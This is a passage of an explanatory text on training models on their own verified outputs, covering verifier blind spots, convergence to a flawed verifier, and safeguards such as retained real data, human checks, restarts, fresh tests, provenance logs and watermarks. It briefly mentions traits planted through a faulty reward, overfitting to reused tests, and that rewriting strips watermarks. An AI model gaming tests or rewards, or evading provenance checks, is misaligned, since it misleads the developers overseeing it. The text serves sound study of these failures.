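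A verifier's persistent blind spot can do far more damage than random errors at the same rate. Suppose a model is correct half of the time and a verifier keeps 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. In the first case, the verifier accepts a random 30% of the wrong answers. In the second, that 30% is always the same type of error, and the verifier accepts every error of that type and rejects all others. The table shows the model's accuracy if it trains only on the newest accepted answers and reproduces them exactly.

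| Generation | Random errors | One blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 90% | 73% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 66% |
| 12 | Nearly 100% | 48% |

The two verifiers look identical at first. The blind spot then limits the model's improvement, because the verifier that has it passes every answer with the undetected error but only 90% of the correct ones. By the twelfth generation, the model is slightly worse than when it started.

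Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove a related result for linear regression. Their verifier has its own estimate $\theta_c$ and accepts an answer if it lies close enough to what that estimate predicts. The model's estimate $\hat\theta^k$ after $k$ rounds satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\theta^k-\theta_c\rVert^2 \le \rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\theta^0-\theta_c\rVert^2+\text{sampling error}, \qquad 0<\rho<1.$$

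If the number of samples grows without limit, the sampling error disappears and the model ends at the verifier's estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. A stricter verifier speeds this up but doesn't change where the model ends.

Suppose a benefit claim takes 100 days, the model first estimates 106, and the verifier estimates 95. If each round halves the gap between the two estimates, the model gives 100.5 days after one round, 97.75 after two and about 96.4 after three. Its error falls from 6 days to half a day and then grows towards 5 days, so a company that stopped testing after the first round would think the filter had solved the problem.

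Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the best of its own images. These were selected by a verifier, a separate network trained on up to 60,000 real digits. With the strongest verifier, the image error (measured by FID, where lower is better) fell quickly and then levelled off. Its best value was 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 digits. Weaker verifiers brought smaller gains, and with some of them the images eventually got worse.

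In a test on news summaries with a small language model, the filtered loop improved for several of its 15 rounds and then levelled off, while an unfiltered loop made no lasting progress. The filter compared each summary with one written by a person. Both tests support using a verifier that has information the model lacks, but they give less reason to trust a judge that learned from much the same data as the model.

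### What the other safeguards cover

Verification controls which answers enter the training set, but it does not preserve old skills or add missing methods. Other safeguards address these problems, but each has limits.

| Safeguard | Problem it reduces | Problem it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping original data | Random losses and accumulating error | Bias in the original data; steady pressure from the verifier | Storage, computation and privacy |
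| Adding fresh human data | Missing methods and outdated requests | Bias among the people who supply the data | Skilled labour |
| Restarting from the initial model | Traits that build up in the weights | Faults in the initial model and in the training data | Repeating earlier training |
| Minimum share for every slice | Neglect of small or unmeasured slices | Drift inside a slice; wrong labels | Places in the training mixture |
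| Unused test items | Overstated progress | The model's faults, and anything the items do not measure | A supply of new tests |
| Provenance records and watermarks | Accidental reuse of model output | Errors in the output itself | Record-keeping and cooperation between developers |

Keeping original data is the best-supported safeguard, in theory and in experiments on language models. Xie and Hu cite a proof that stability requires a sufficiently high share of real data. Reserving a fixed part of every mixture for the original data keeps that share from shrinking as generated data accumulate. But the original data do not include what users have begun to ask since the company collected them.

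Fresh human examples can fill gaps in the training data, but they take a lot of time to write. In the worked example, slice C lacked 170 successful answers. If an expert needs 15 minutes to write each one, filling the gap takes about 43 hours. People can provide outside judgement in less time by checking a random sample of machine-written answers. At three minutes each, checking 100 accepted answers takes five hours. If ten are wrong, the true error rate among accepted answers is probably between about 6% and 17%. The company should also sample rejected answers, since otherwise it will not notice when the verifier discards correct but unusual work.

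Restarting mostly stopped planted traits from growing under preference training, but a gender gap widened in both biography-writing loops that restarted. Restarting is also harder the more often a company updates its model. Cursor's five-hour cycle allows about 33 updates a week, and a restart after a week would have to reproduce the useful effects of all of them. It would also mean training on data from older versions of the model, which Cursor tries to avoid.

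Minimum shares are usually one part of a larger method, so their separate effect is harder to judge. Yi and colleagues kept the best 10% of images for each digit separately, because otherwise the digits that were easiest to draw would have dominated. They think their verifier still rejected too many of the harder forms within each digit. A small minimum can also use up much of the mixture when there are many slices. With 400 slices, guaranteeing each one 0.1% takes 40% of the mixture. If the mixture has 100,000 examples, each slice is still guaranteed only 100, few enough to miss a rare method by chance.

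Testing on fresh items makes the measurement more accurate but does not improve the model. In the experiments on rewritten instructions, fresh items removed the average bias from the reported gain. Developers who use the same tests to set the mixture in every round can adapt the model to those tests, even if no test question appears in the training data. They need one set of tests to choose the mixture and another to check the result. The second set is no longer independent once its results influence training.

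Provenance records help developers find the source of a fault. The logs in *Agentic Routing* show whether a record came from ordinary service, exploration, a replay of an old task or a special evaluation. For training on answers, a company would also want to record the model version that wrote each answer, the reward used to train that version and the verifier that accepted the answer. Developers who discovered a faulty reward could then look up the affected examples. OpenAI had to search its fine-tuning data for the names of creatures, which works only if the fault leaves a recognisable word.

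Watermarks can help with text that arrives without such records. Xie and Hu report proposals to use them to identify and filter out synthetic data. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two new halves at each position, and the model slightly favours tokens from one half. Text without the watermark contains on average about 100 favoured tokens in every 200, with a standard deviation of about 7. A 200-token text with 130 is more than four standard deviations above that average, so it probably carries the watermark.

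Watermarking identifies only text from developers who use a watermark and share a way to detect it, and heavy rewriting can remove the signal. It also cannot distinguish a correct formula from a wrong one, so a company that filtered out all watermarked text might discard the verified repairs in its own logs along with the machine-written web pages.
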